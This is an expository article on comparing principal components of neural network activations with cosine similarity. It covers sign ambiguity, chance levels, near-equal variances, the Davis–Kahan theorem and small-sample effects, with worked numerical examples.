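# Comparing principal components across neural networks with cosine similarity

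## What is compared when two models' principal components are compared

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for describing a large table of numbers with fewer numbers. It finds the directions along which the data spread out most, so an analyst can keep the first few and ignore the rest. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace the method to Pearson and Hotelling in the early twentieth century and note that it became practical for large datasets only with electronic computers. As early as 1991, Elman used PCA to follow how the internal states of a small neural network changed as it read sentences word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

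Researchers now also use PCA to compare networks. They run it on the internal activity of two models, or of one model on two sets of inputs, take the leading direction from each run, and report the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine is easy to calculate, and most of the difficulty is in working out what the two directions describe.

### Activations, directions and scores

When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Studies of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, usually take activations from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the stream after a layer as the stream before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention module and multi-layer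 perceptron. Because each layer adds its outputs to the stream, the 17th number in the vector occupies the same slot after layer 5 as after layer 20. The number of slots is the model's width, d. The models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) have widths of 3,584 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B), 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5,120 (two larger Qwen models).

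A researcher collects activations for n inputs and stacks them as the rows of an n × d matrix. The researcher chooses what each row represents, which may be the activation at a single token or an average over the last few tokens of a prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had chat models play several hundred characters and averaged the activations over each character's responses, giving roughly one row per character. PCA on those rows describes how the model's activations vary across characters, whereas PCA on one row per token of ordinary text would describe how they vary across tokens, even in the same model at the same layer.

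The next step is centring: from each column the researcher subtracts that column's mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. Without it, the leading direction can simply point from the origin towards the middle of the cloud. Call the centred matrix X. Its covariance matrix is

C = XᵀX / n

a d-by-d table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, the covariance of each pair of coordinates. (Much software divides by n − 1, which rescales every variance alike and leaves the directions where they were.)

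Now take any unit vector v in activation space. Projecting each centred activation onto v gives one number per input, and the variance of those numbers is vᵀCv. The first principal direction, PC1, is the v that makes this variance as large as possible. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, describes the rest as a loop: among all directions perpendicular to those already chosen, pick the one with the most variance, and repeat. There is no need to search, though. Jolliffe and Cadima show that every solution satisfies

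Cv = λv

so the principal directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along its direction. Dividing λ by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that direction's share of the total variance. The position of one input along a principal direction is its score.

Jolliffe and Cadima reserve "principal component" for the column of scores and complain that some authors also use it for the eigenvector. When a paper on neural networks reports a cosine between two PC1s, the cosine is nearly always between the eigenvectors.

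One factorisation, the singular value decomposition, delivers the directions and the scores together:

X = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal directions, each with d entries, one per coordinate of activation space. The columns of U have n entries, one per input, and describe how the inputs are spread along each direction. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, whose squares divided by n are the eigenvalues. The scores are the product U S. A cosine between two models' PC1s compares columns of V, which makes sense only if each coordinate means the same thing in both models. Comparing columns of U requires only that both models processed the same inputs in the same order.

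### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite vectors, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for vectors that point the same way. Principal directions have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product. Most authors take its absolute value, which runs from 0 to 1, because the sign of a principal direction is arbitrary. Equal changes in the absolute cosine do not correspond to equal changes in angle. A value of 0.95 corresponds to about 18°, 0.87 to about 30°, and 0.50 to 60°.

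The units of each coordinate affect the result. Some analysts divide every column by its standard deviation before running PCA, and Jolliffe and Cadima warn that the resulting directions differ from those of the unscaled data and are not directly related to them. This matters for language models because a few coordinates of the residual stream carry very large values. Tsatsos compared a direction in a base model with the corresponding direction in models trained further from it. Each direction was a difference between two class means, not a principal direction, but the cosine works the same way. On unscaled activations from one model family, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used, and Tsatsos declined to interpret it. When the activations were scaled, using each model's own standard deviations instead of the base model's changed the cosine by at most 0.013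 at the layers used.

### An example by hand

Suppose a model has only two coordinates, and four inputs produce the activations below. Their mean is (3, 2).

| Input | Activation | Centred activation | Score on PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 |
| 3 | (4, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 4 | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The squares of the first centred coordinate add up to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, and dividing by four gives a variance of 2.5. The second coordinate has the same variance. The products of the two coordinates add up to 4 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 6, which gives a covariance of 1.5. So the covariance matrix has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5).

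Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), which is 4 times the original vector. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) unchanged. The eigenvalues are therefore 4 and 1. PC1 is (1, 1) rescaled to length one, or (0.71, 0.71), and it accounts for 4/5, or 80%, of the variance. The scores in the last column are the dot products of the centred activations with PC1. In the decomposition, the first column of V is (0.71, 0.71), the first singular value is 4, and the first column of U is (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0).

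If two new inputs with activations (5, 1) and (1, 3) replace inputs 3 and 4, the mean is still (3, 2), but the covariance matrix now has rows (4, 1) and (1, 2.5). Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (9, 4.5), so (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.5; the other eigenvalue is 2. The new PC1 is (0.89, 0.45) and accounts for 69% of the variance. The cosine between the old PC1 and the new one is 3/√10, or 0.95.

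The absolute cosine of 0.95 reflects only the 18° angle between the two PC1 directions. It doesn't capture the fall in PC1's share of the variance from 80% to 69%, or the change in the scores of the inputs in the third and fourth rows from zero to 1.34 and −1.34. Two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64, compared with about 0.012 in 4,096 dimensions, so an absolute cosine of 0.95 is much less likely to arise by chance in a language model than in this two-dimensional example.

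Psychologists used this calculation long before anyone applied it to language models. In factor analysis, a relative of PCA they use on questionnaires, each factor has a vector of loadings, one per question, and the cosine between two loading vectors is called Tucker's congruence coefficient. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, credit the idea to Burt in 1948 and its popularity to Tucker's work of 1951. Researchers usually treat 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and anything above 0.95 as a sign that two factors are equal, but Lovik and colleagues list proposed cut-offs from 0.80 to 0.95 and describe most of them as rules of thumb. The two PC1s in the example, at 0.949, fall just below the strictest cut-off. I would not apply these thresholds to neural networks, because they come from experience with questionnaires, where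 each entry in the loading vector refers to the same question in both samples.

Lovik and colleagues also propose a modified coefficient, which takes the absolute value of each product before summing. It is easy to confuse with the absolute cosine, which takes the absolute value only after summing. For the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the absolute cosine is 0 and the modified coefficient is 1.

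### Three comparisons that look alike

The formula is the same whether the two directions come from one model or from two strangers. What it can reveal is not.

When one model is run on two datasets, the activations share coordinates because the same weights produced them. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) splits one network's activations by environment or context, fits principal directions to each part, and keeps enough of them to cover a fixed proportion of the variance, such as 95%. The score is the cosine of the smallest principal angle, which is the smallest angle between any line in one set's span and any line in the other's. This measure is lenient because a single shared line is enough for a perfect score. Since there is only one network, a low score means at most that the two datasets vary along different directions inside it.

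When the comparison is between **a model and its fine-tuned descendant**, the descendant starts out with its parent's coordinates, because fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model. It can then drift from them, by an amount that depends on the training. Tsatsos found that activations for the same prompt had cosines of 0.9998 or higher between base models and versions trained only by reinforcement learning, but 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model. Across four model families, distillation or instruction tuning turned the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 17° to 35°. Yet a linear classifier fitted to the base model still worked on the descendants with almost no change in accuracy, so the inherited coordinates were evidently still usable.

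Lu and colleagues compared the principal directions themselves. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the role-playing responses that the instruction-tuned version had written, ran the same PCA on both models, and found cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the top three directions, or angles of roughly 22, 30 and 34 degrees. Using the same text for both models was sensible because differences in what the models wrote could otherwise have been mistaken for differences in how they represent text.

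**Two independently trained models** do not automatically share coordinates, even if they have the same architecture and learned from the same data, because training starts from random numbers. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (Musil, 2019) reports that two runs of one experiment can produce completely different spaces for the word vectors in translation models, so a given direction has no fixed meaning. If the models differ in width, the cosine is undefined, since a vector of 3,584 numbers has no dot product with one of 4,096. Equal widths can be more misleading, because the software returns a number even if the coordinates do not match. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two image models of the same width trained on different datasets. The models arranged the same images in similar ways, but the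 cosine between their activations was extremely low until the researchers rotated one model's coordinates to match the other's.

Careful authors avoid the direct cosine in this situation. Musil instead related each principal component to parts of speech, and found the same pattern in three runs with different random starts. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma with Qwen and Llama by checking whether the same characters lay towards the same ends of each model's PC1, and found correlations above 0.92. Both comparisons rely on inputs that the models share.

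### The inference at issue

Researchers usually take a high absolute cosine to mean that two models share internal structure, and a low one to mean that their structures differ. Lu and colleagues, for example, conclude from the high Gemma cosines that the main axes of character were probably present before instruction tuning and came from the pre-training text. Five things can make these inferences wrong: the arbitrary sign of a principal direction, near-equal eigenvalues, sampling error, mismatched coordinates, and pooling, in which a researcher fits one set of directions to data combined from several models or datasets.

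## Why the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and what the absolute value removes

For any eigenvector v of the covariance matrix C, with eigenvalue λ,

C(−v) = −Cv = −λv = λ(−v)

so −v is an eigenvector too, with the same eigenvalue. It also has length 1, and the data have the same variance along it. PCA determines a line through activation space but not which end of the line is the front. In the singular value decomposition, reversing a column of V reverses the matching column of U, and the two minus signs cancel in the product U S Vᵀ. With k components there are 2ᵏ combinations of signs, as Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, point out, so ten components have 1,024 equally correct versions. (Equal eigenvalues allow even more freedom, because any perpendicular directions within their shared subspace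 will do.)

Software has to return one of the two signs, and which one it returns is a by-product of the calculation. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, ran two standard MATLAB routines on the same small matrix and got opposite signs for the first three pairs of singular vectors. One of the routines has a random component, so its results can differ between runs on the same matrix. They also ran the decomposition twice on random samples of 200 from a set of 265 photographs of ten people, and displayed the leading vectors as images. The second image, and occasionally the third, came back as a photographic negative.

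A software update can also flip the sign. According to the release notes *Version 1.5*, PCA in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, now sets signs from the entries of the components instead of from the transformed data. Two researchers with different versions installed could therefore get opposite PC1s from identical activations. In the four-input example, that would change the cosine between the two PC1s from 0.95 to −0.95.

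Sign reversals are especially troublesome when an analyst repeats PCA on changing data. When a component's sign flips, so does its coefficient in any later regression, and *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (2019) shows that a time series of such coefficients becomes impossible to interpret. The same problem affects anyone who follows PC1 scores through a model's layers or across training checkpoints.

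### Lines instead of arrows

Taking the absolute value of the cosine treats each principal direction as a line. Another way to do this is to replace the unit vector v with the matrix vvᵀ, which projects onto the line and is the same for v and −v. For two directions a and b, the trace of the product of their matrices is the squared cosine, (a · b)².

The squared cosine has a useful property. Let v₁ to v_d be an orthonormal basis, meaning d perpendicular directions of length 1, such as the complete set of principal directions from one model. For any unit vector a,

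(a · v₁)² + (a · v₂)² + … + (a · v_d)² = 1

by Pythagoras. In the two-dimensional example, the old PC1 has a squared cosine of 0.9 with the new PC1 and 0.1 with the new PC2. The third component in the comparison of base and instruction-tuned Gemma by Lu and colleagues had a cosine of 0.83 with its counterpart, which squares to 0.69. The other 0.31 must lie along other directions, and the single cosine gives no hint of which. An absolute cosine of 0.5 between two PC1s leaves 0.75 unaccounted for, and if all of that lies along the second model's PC2, the absolute cosine with PC2 is 0.87.

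The squared version also extends to several components at once. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracks small sets of directions through the later training of language models with a score called projector overlap. For two sets of r directions, this score is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces they span. It is 1 when the subspaces are the same, whatever the signs of the directions. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of r/d, which is about 0.002 for ten directions in 4,096 dimensions but 0.5 for ten directions in 20.

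### How large the absolute cosine is by chance

The sum of squares gives the chance level. If a is a random direction, none of the d basis directions has an advantage, so the average squared cosine with each is 1/d. When d is large, the signed cosine follows a nearly normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so

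average |cos| ≈ √(2/(πd))

The table gives the result for three values of d. The third column is the value that a single random comparison exceeds one time in twenty. The last column is the average highest value from comparing a random direction with ten mutually perpendicular directions.

| Dimensions | Average absolute cosine | Exceeded 5% of the time | Average best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
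| 512 | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.029 |

A model's width is often the wrong dimension to use with this table. An absolute cosine of 0.2 is far above the chance level for a width of 4,096. But if the activations from both runs vary only within the same 20 dimensions, both PC1s must lie in those dimensions, where two unrelated directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.18. If each run's activations instead vary within a separate, randomly placed 20-dimensional subspace, the chance level is still near 0.012.

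Real activations seldom vary in exactly 20 dimensions and not at all in the rest. A rough substitute for d is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. This equals d when all the variances are equal and falls towards 1 as more of the variance lies in a single direction. The few very large coordinates in the residual stream can reduce it to a small number unless the analyst rescales them first.

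Measuring the chance level is safer than assuming it. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* for a score that involves fitting a rotation on five emotions and testing it on a sixth. They shuffled the emotion labels 500 times and repeated the whole procedure, including the fit, after each shuffle. Shuffling only the final scores would have missed any agreement that the fitting itself creates.

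Averaging does not lower the chance level of an absolute cosine. Suppose a researcher compares 100 pairs of unrelated directions in 20 dimensions. The signed cosines are positive about as often as negative, so their average will typically be within about 0.02 of zero. The absolute cosines will average about 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.013. Adding more pairs will shrink the standard error, but the average will stay near 0.18. A researcher who tests that average against zero will therefore find a highly significant similarity between unrelated directions.

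Averaging signed cosines between principal components can hide real agreement, because the signs are arbitrary. For example, cosines of 0.9, −0.9, 0.9 and −0.9 in four layers average to zero, although the two components lie along nearly the same line in every layer. The absolute value is the right choice here, provided the result is compared with the level expected by chance.

Searching for the best match raises the chance level further. In 20 dimensions, comparing one model's PC1 with ten of another model's components and reporting the highest value raises the average chance result from 0.18 to 0.43. Searching across layers as well raises it again. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* uses a lenient measure, the smallest principal angle, which is in effect the best match between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. Two 11-dimensional subspaces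 of a 20-dimensional space always share at least one line, so they get a perfect score even if they are random.

### Rules for choosing a sign

Many analysts would prefer to fix the signs, since scores and plots depend on them. The most common rule in software is to make the entry with the largest absolute value positive. HyperSpy, another Python library, applies this rule to the columns of U by default and offers V as an alternative. In a column of U, the largest entry belongs to the input with the most extreme score. In the four-input example, the first column of U is (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), so inputs 1 and 2 tie and rounding error could determine the sign.

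Near-ties in V can also cause the rule to give almost identical directions opposite signs. For example, (0.71, −0.70) and (0.70, −0.71) are less than one degree apart. The rule leaves the first unchanged because its largest entry in absolute value is already positive, but flips the second to (−0.70, 0.71). Their cosine goes from almost 1 to almost −1. Bro and colleagues call the rule ad hoc and object that it makes the output repeatable without making the sign meaningful.

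The rule also works only if the order of the coordinates has a meaning. *Laplacian Canonization* (Ma, Wang and Wang, 2023) studies eigenvectors of graphs, where the numbering of the entries is arbitrary. It proves that no rule can choose a sign for (1, −1) in that setting, because swapping the entries gives (−1, 1), which is the vector's negative. Such vectors are uncommon, and the paper's best rule left only 2.2% to 3.0% of eigenvectors without a sign in three collections of molecules. Exact ties should be even rarer in activations, which are long lists of unrounded numbers, so the practical concern is near-ties.

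Bro and colleagues propose making the vector v point the way most of the data point. For each row x of the data matrix, they square the dot product x · v and give the square the dot product's original sign. They then add up the results and reverse v if the total is negative. This works well on data that have not been centred. Their example is a table of drinking habits, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries. Every number in the table is positive, yet MATLAB returned a first singular vector with only negative entries, which the rule would reverse.

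PCA centres the data, however, which removes most of what the rule relies on. In the four-input example, the scores are 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0, so the signed squares sum to zero. Bro and colleagues' full method then relies on the columns of the matrix, which amounts to checking whether the positive or the negative entries of v have the larger sum of squares. This determines the sign in the example, but a positive entry in a given coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning. Bro and colleagues acknowledge that the sign becomes arbitrary when the dot products are close to zero.

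When an analyst repeats PCA on resampled versions of one dataset, the original components are a natural reference for choosing signs. *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) describes reversing any resampled component that has a negative dot product with the original. Without this step, the confidence interval for an entry can include zero even if the entry's size barely changes from sample to sample. If a researcher applies the same step when comparing two models, any negative cosine becomes positive, so the result is the same as taking the absolute value.

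When three models are compared, the signs of the cosines contain information that the absolute value discards. Suppose component A has a cosine of 0.6 with both B and C, while B and C have a cosine of −0.28. Reversing any one component changes the signs of two cosines, so the product of all three stays negative and no choice of signs makes them all positive. A table of absolute cosines (0.6, 0.6 and 0.28) would be the same if the cosine between B and C were +0.28.

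Labelled examples allow a more meaningful choice of sign. Zou, Phan and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering* (2023), look for directions that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and multiply the first principal component by a sign taken from labelled examples. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for changing model behaviour through activations, reverses the direction if positive examples have a lower average projection onto it than negative ones. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes choosing the sign by a majority vote among labelled examples, separately at each layer.

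A majority vote over the labelled examples and a comparison of class averages can give PC1 different signs. If three positive examples score 1, 1 and −5 and all the negative examples score 0, the vote keeps the direction and the comparison reverses it. More seriously, if PC1 has little to do with the label, both classes have nearly the same average score, so a few examples decide the sign, and neighbouring layers can end up with opposite signs for that reason alone. The rule also puts the labelled class on the positive side in both models, so finding it there is not evidence that the models are similar.

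Anchor items can also fix the sign, without two labelled classes. The researcher chooses a few inputs, or a set of outside ratings, and orients the component to agree with them. The researcher has to choose the anchors before seeing the scores, because someone who has seen the scores can pick anchors that produce the desired agreement. Anchors also fail when they barely correlate with the component, as happened in the emotion study by Xing and colleagues.

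### Opposite signs in a study of six emotions

Xing and colleagues examined three vision-language models, which take images and text as input: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. They used stories, photographs of faces and synthetic images from seven sources to represent anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For each model and source, they averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the mean of all six, removed directions along which neutral inputs also varied, and rescaled the results to length 1. They then ran PCA on the six vectors and compared the positions of the emotions along each component, which doesn't require shared coordinates.

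They fixed the signs using human ratings from 1977, orienting PC1 to agree with ratings of pleasantness (valence) and PC2 to agree with ratings of arousal, or how activated an emotion makes people feel. The ratings were a good reference for PC1, with a median correlation of 0.90 across the 21 combinations of model and source. The median for PC2 was 0.58, and some combinations were far below it.

The lowest correlation between any two sets of PC2 positions was −0.92, between Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on the same collection of face photographs, AffectNet. If the signs of both components are right, the two models order the emotions in nearly opposite ways. However, the correlations with human arousal that anchor those signs are only 0.23 and 0.03. A correlation across six items is a cosine in five dimensions, because subtracting the mean removes one, and unrelated directions in five dimensions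 have an average absolute cosine of about 0.38. Both arousal correlations are therefore weaker than a typical chance result.

If the 0.03 had been −0.03, the rule would have reversed that component, and the −0.92 would have become 0.92. Xing and colleagues therefore warn against taking the negative value as evidence that the models encode opposite orderings of arousal. Their other results support this warning. On a similarity measure that uses all six vectors and ignores rotation and sign, every pair of models scored at least 0.94 when the source was the same. The absolute correlation of 0.92 describes the two PC2s better than −0.92 does, but it is not strong evidence by itself, because it is based on only six emotions and this pair was chosen as the most extreme of 210.

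### Random signs before PCA

Some methods introduce random signs on purpose. To find a direction for a concept, a researcher can collect pairs of inputs, one with the concept and one without, subtract the activations within each pair, and run PCA on the differences. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) describes a version that multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random before PCA.

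The reason is centring. Suppose four differences, always "with" minus "without", are (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). They share the 2 in the first coordinate, which is presumably the concept. Their mean is (2, 0), so centring leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and PC1 is the second axis, perpendicular to the concept. If the researcher first reverses the last two differences, the mean is zero, centring changes nothing, and the variances along the two axes are 4 and 1. PC1 is then the first axis, as intended.

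Suppose the differences have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. PCA on the original differences analyses Σ, while PCA after reversing the sign of each difference at random analyses approximately Σ + μμᵀ. The extra term pulls PC1 towards μ. If μ is long compared with the scatter around it, PC1 will be close to μ, but otherwise PC1 can still be an unrelated source of variation.

Reversing exactly half of the pairs works too. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) does this with about 4,000 pairs of slow and fast reasoning. One of the two variants in *EasySteer* subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members, so each pair's difference appears once in each direction, at half its original length.

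All of these methods recover the line along which the concept varies by discarding the information about which end is which, so the researcher has to restore it afterwards. In the study of thinking speed, the last step is to average the scores of the slow-to-fast differences and reverse the component if the average is negative.

### When the sign has to stay

A difference of means doesn't need the absolute value because its sign isn't arbitrary. It is the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples, so it points from negative to positive and reverses only if someone swaps the labels. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* notes that this simpler method has often recovered directions better than PCA.

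For such directions, the absolute value can hide a reversal. If the honest-minus-dishonest directions in a model and its fine-tuned descendant had a cosine of −0.9, fine-tuning would have nearly reversed the direction, but the absolute cosine of 0.9 would suggest that it had barely changed. The signed cosine also has a chance average of zero, so averaging it over many independent comparisons cancels noise.

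The sign matters most in steering, where a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Xing and colleagues added emotion vectors to Qwen3-VL's activations as it processed photographs of faces. A positive multiple raised the log-probability of the matching emotion word by 4.96 on average and lowered those of the other five by 1.43. A negative multiple lowered the log-probability of the matching word and raised those of the others.

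Beaglehole and colleagues observe that the sign of their concept vectors matters only for steering. A detector trained on the projections can learn a negative weight and work just as well, but nothing corrects a steering vector that points backwards. They add a vector at every layer, so sign errors in half of the layers would push the model in opposing directions. Because the absolute value discards the sign, a researcher who borrows a PC1 from another run based on an absolute cosine of 0.95 still has to test which way it steers the model.

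## How near-equal variances and small samples change principal components

Running PCA twice on the same model, with fresh inputs from the same source, can produce two PC1s with low cosine similarity, even after taking the absolute value to remove the arbitrary sign. If the activations vary almost equally along two directions, a tiny change in the inputs can rotate PC1 by a large angle. If there are few inputs compared with the model's width, PC1 picks up chance patterns that will not recur in the next sample.

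### When two variances are nearly equal

Suppose the activations have the same maximum variance λ along two perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂, and less variance in every direction perpendicular to both. Every unit vector v in the plane of v₁ and v₂ then satisfies Cv = λv, where C is the covariance matrix, so every direction in that plane is an equally good PC1. The one the software returns depends on rounding error.

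Near-ties cause almost as much trouble. Take a covariance matrix with rows (1 + δ, ε) and (ε, 1), where δ is the difference between the two variances and ε is a small covariance that happens to appear in this sample. Without ε, PC1 would be the first axis. With it, the variance along a line at angle θ to the first axis is

1 + δ/2 + (δ/2) cos 2θ + ε sin 2θ

This is largest when tan 2θ = 2ε/δ, so PC1 turns by

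θ = ½ arctan(2ε/δ)

The table shows the effect of ε = 0.02 for four values of δ. In the last column, a second sample has a covariance of −0.02, so its PC1 rotates in the opposite direction.

| Difference in variance (δ) | Turn of PC1 | Absolute cosine with the first axis | Absolute cosine between the two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3° | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 10.9° | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 31.7° | 0.85 | 0.45 |
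| 0 | 45° | 0.71 | 0 |

The last column is closer to what happens in practice, because both samples contain errors. Even when PC1 turns a lot, the variance along it increases very little. When δ is 0.02, PC1 turns by almost 32 degrees, but the variance along the new PC1 is 1.032, only about 1% more than the 1.020 along the first axis.

### Components that change places

PCA ranks components by variance, so a small change in variance can swap two components' order. Suppose one dataset has variances of 5.1 and 5.0 along two perpendicular directions, and another has 5.0 and 5.1 along the same two. The absolute cosine between the PC1s is 0, although each PC1 is identical to the other dataset's PC2.

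Sampling error alone can swap the order of two components with nearly equal variances. For normally distributed data and many more inputs than dimensions, the standard error of a component's variance λ is about λ√(2/n). *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (Johnstone and Yang, 2018) gives the version for high dimensions. Suppose the true variances along two directions are 10 and 9.5, and ignore all other directions. With 400 inputs, the sample variance along the first direction minus that along the second has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.98. This difference is negative about 30% of the time, and PC1 then lies nearer to the true second direction than to the true first. With two samples, the chance that this happens in exactly one is about 42%. With 6,400 inputs per sample, the standard deviation drops to 0.24, and about 2% of samples have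 the wrong order.

When two variances are exactly equal, more precise measurement doesn't stabilize their principal components. In *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*, Chandak and Yun (2026) construct an example with true variances of 2, 2 and 1, and add an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The leading direction keeps switching between the first axis and a line close to the second, however small the error becomes.

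### The Davis–Kahan theorem

The ratio of ε to δ in the two-dimensional case has a general counterpart. Davis and Kahan proved in 1970 that a change in a matrix can turn an eigenvector only so far if its eigenvalue is well separated from the others. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a form that is easier to apply. Let C and C′ be two covariance matrices, and let θ be the angle between their j-th principal directions, treated as lines. Then

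sin θ ≤ 2‖C′ − C‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

The numerator contains the operator norm of C′ − C, which is the largest difference between the two matrices in variance along any single direction. The λs are the eigenvalues of C, in descending order. The denominator is the eigengap, the distance from the component's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue, and it must be greater than zero. PC1 has the largest eigenvalue, so its eigengap is λ₁ − λ₂.

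In the two-dimensional example, the operator norm of the change is 0.02. With a gap of 0.5, the theorem limits sin θ to 0.08, or an angle of 4.6°, which is twice the true angle. With a gap of 0.02, the limit is 2, which doesn't restrict the angle because no sine exceeds 1.

Yu and colleagues explain the factor of 2 with an example in which the true variances are 3 and 1. If the first falls to just under 2 and the second rises to 2, the components swap and the angle is 90°, although each variance has changed by only about half of the original gap.

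The theorem holds for any two symmetric matrices. Statisticians usually take C as the true covariance matrix and C′ as the sample version, but a researcher can also use the covariance matrices from two runs. This form needs the eigenvalue gap from only one of the matrices, whereas the older form's denominator mixes eigenvalues from both.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it requires large gaps. Tran and Vu (2025) state in *Davis-Kahan Theorem Under a Moderate Gap Condition* that the classical form guarantees a sine of 0.01 only when the gap is about 157 times the operator norm of the change. That sine corresponds to an angle of 0.6°, which is stricter than model comparisons need. For an absolute cosine of 0.95, the form above requires a gap 6.4 times the norm. Tran and Vu also prove a bound for gaps as small as four times the norm. Roughly, this bound divides the full norm by the eigenvalue,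 and the gap divides only the part of the change that acts within the leading directions. When the change is random noise, that part is usually much smaller than the full change, so a moderate gap is often safer than the classical theorem suggests.

### Too few inputs for the width of the model

A large eigengap is no protection against a small sample if the model is wide. The standard way to study this is to assume one strong direction with variance 1 + l, and a variance of 1 in every other direction. Let g = d/n, the model's width divided by the number of independent inputs. When d and n are both large, the squared cosine between the sample PC1 and the true one is about

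(1 − g/l²) / (1 + g/l)

if l is greater than √g, and about zero if it isn't. Johnstone and Yang prove this without assuming normally distributed data, and Chandak and Yun use the same formula.

For 400 inputs, a width of 4,096 and l = 10, g is 10.24 and the squared cosine is 0.44. The absolute cosine is therefore 0.67, so the sample PC1 is about 48° from the true direction, even though that direction has 11 times the variance of any other.

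The two-dimensional formula helps explain this. In a sample of 400, the covariance between the position along the true PC1 and any one of the 4,095 other coordinates is zero on average, but its typical size is √(11/400), or 0.17. With a gap of 10, a covariance of that size turns PC1 by slightly less than one degree. The 4,095 small turns are in perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras' theorem they combine into a tilt of about 47°.

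A second sample has its own 4,095 accidental covariances. The two PC1s share only their components along the true direction, because their accidental parts are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each PC1 has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with the true direction, so the expected absolute cosine between them is 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.44. Chandak and Yun prove that, in general, the squared cosine between PC1s from two independent samples is the product of their squared cosines with the true direction. The table shows how the example changes with sample size.

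| Inputs per sample | Absolute cosine with the true PC1 | Absolute cosine between two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 40,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Below about 41 inputs (d/l²), the formula gives zero. A large sample for one model doesn't make up for a small sample for the other. With 400 inputs for one model and 40,000 for the other, the expected absolute cosine is 0.66.

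These ratios of width to inputs are extreme by the standards of other fields. Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices*, treat sampling noise as a problem at a ratio of 0.2, which comes from ten years of daily returns for 500 stocks. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, show that the sample PC1 converges to the true direction only if the ratio goes to zero, because otherwise there are too many dimensions in which to find a spurious maximum. Lu and colleagues' study of characters used several hundred rows from a model thousands of coordinates wide, so its ratio was well above 1.

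In a small sample, the largest eigenvalues overstate the true variances. In the 400-input example, Johnstone and Yang's formulas give a sample variance of about 22 along PC1, twice the true value of 11. Directions that contain only noise have sample variances of up to 17.6, although their true variance is 1.

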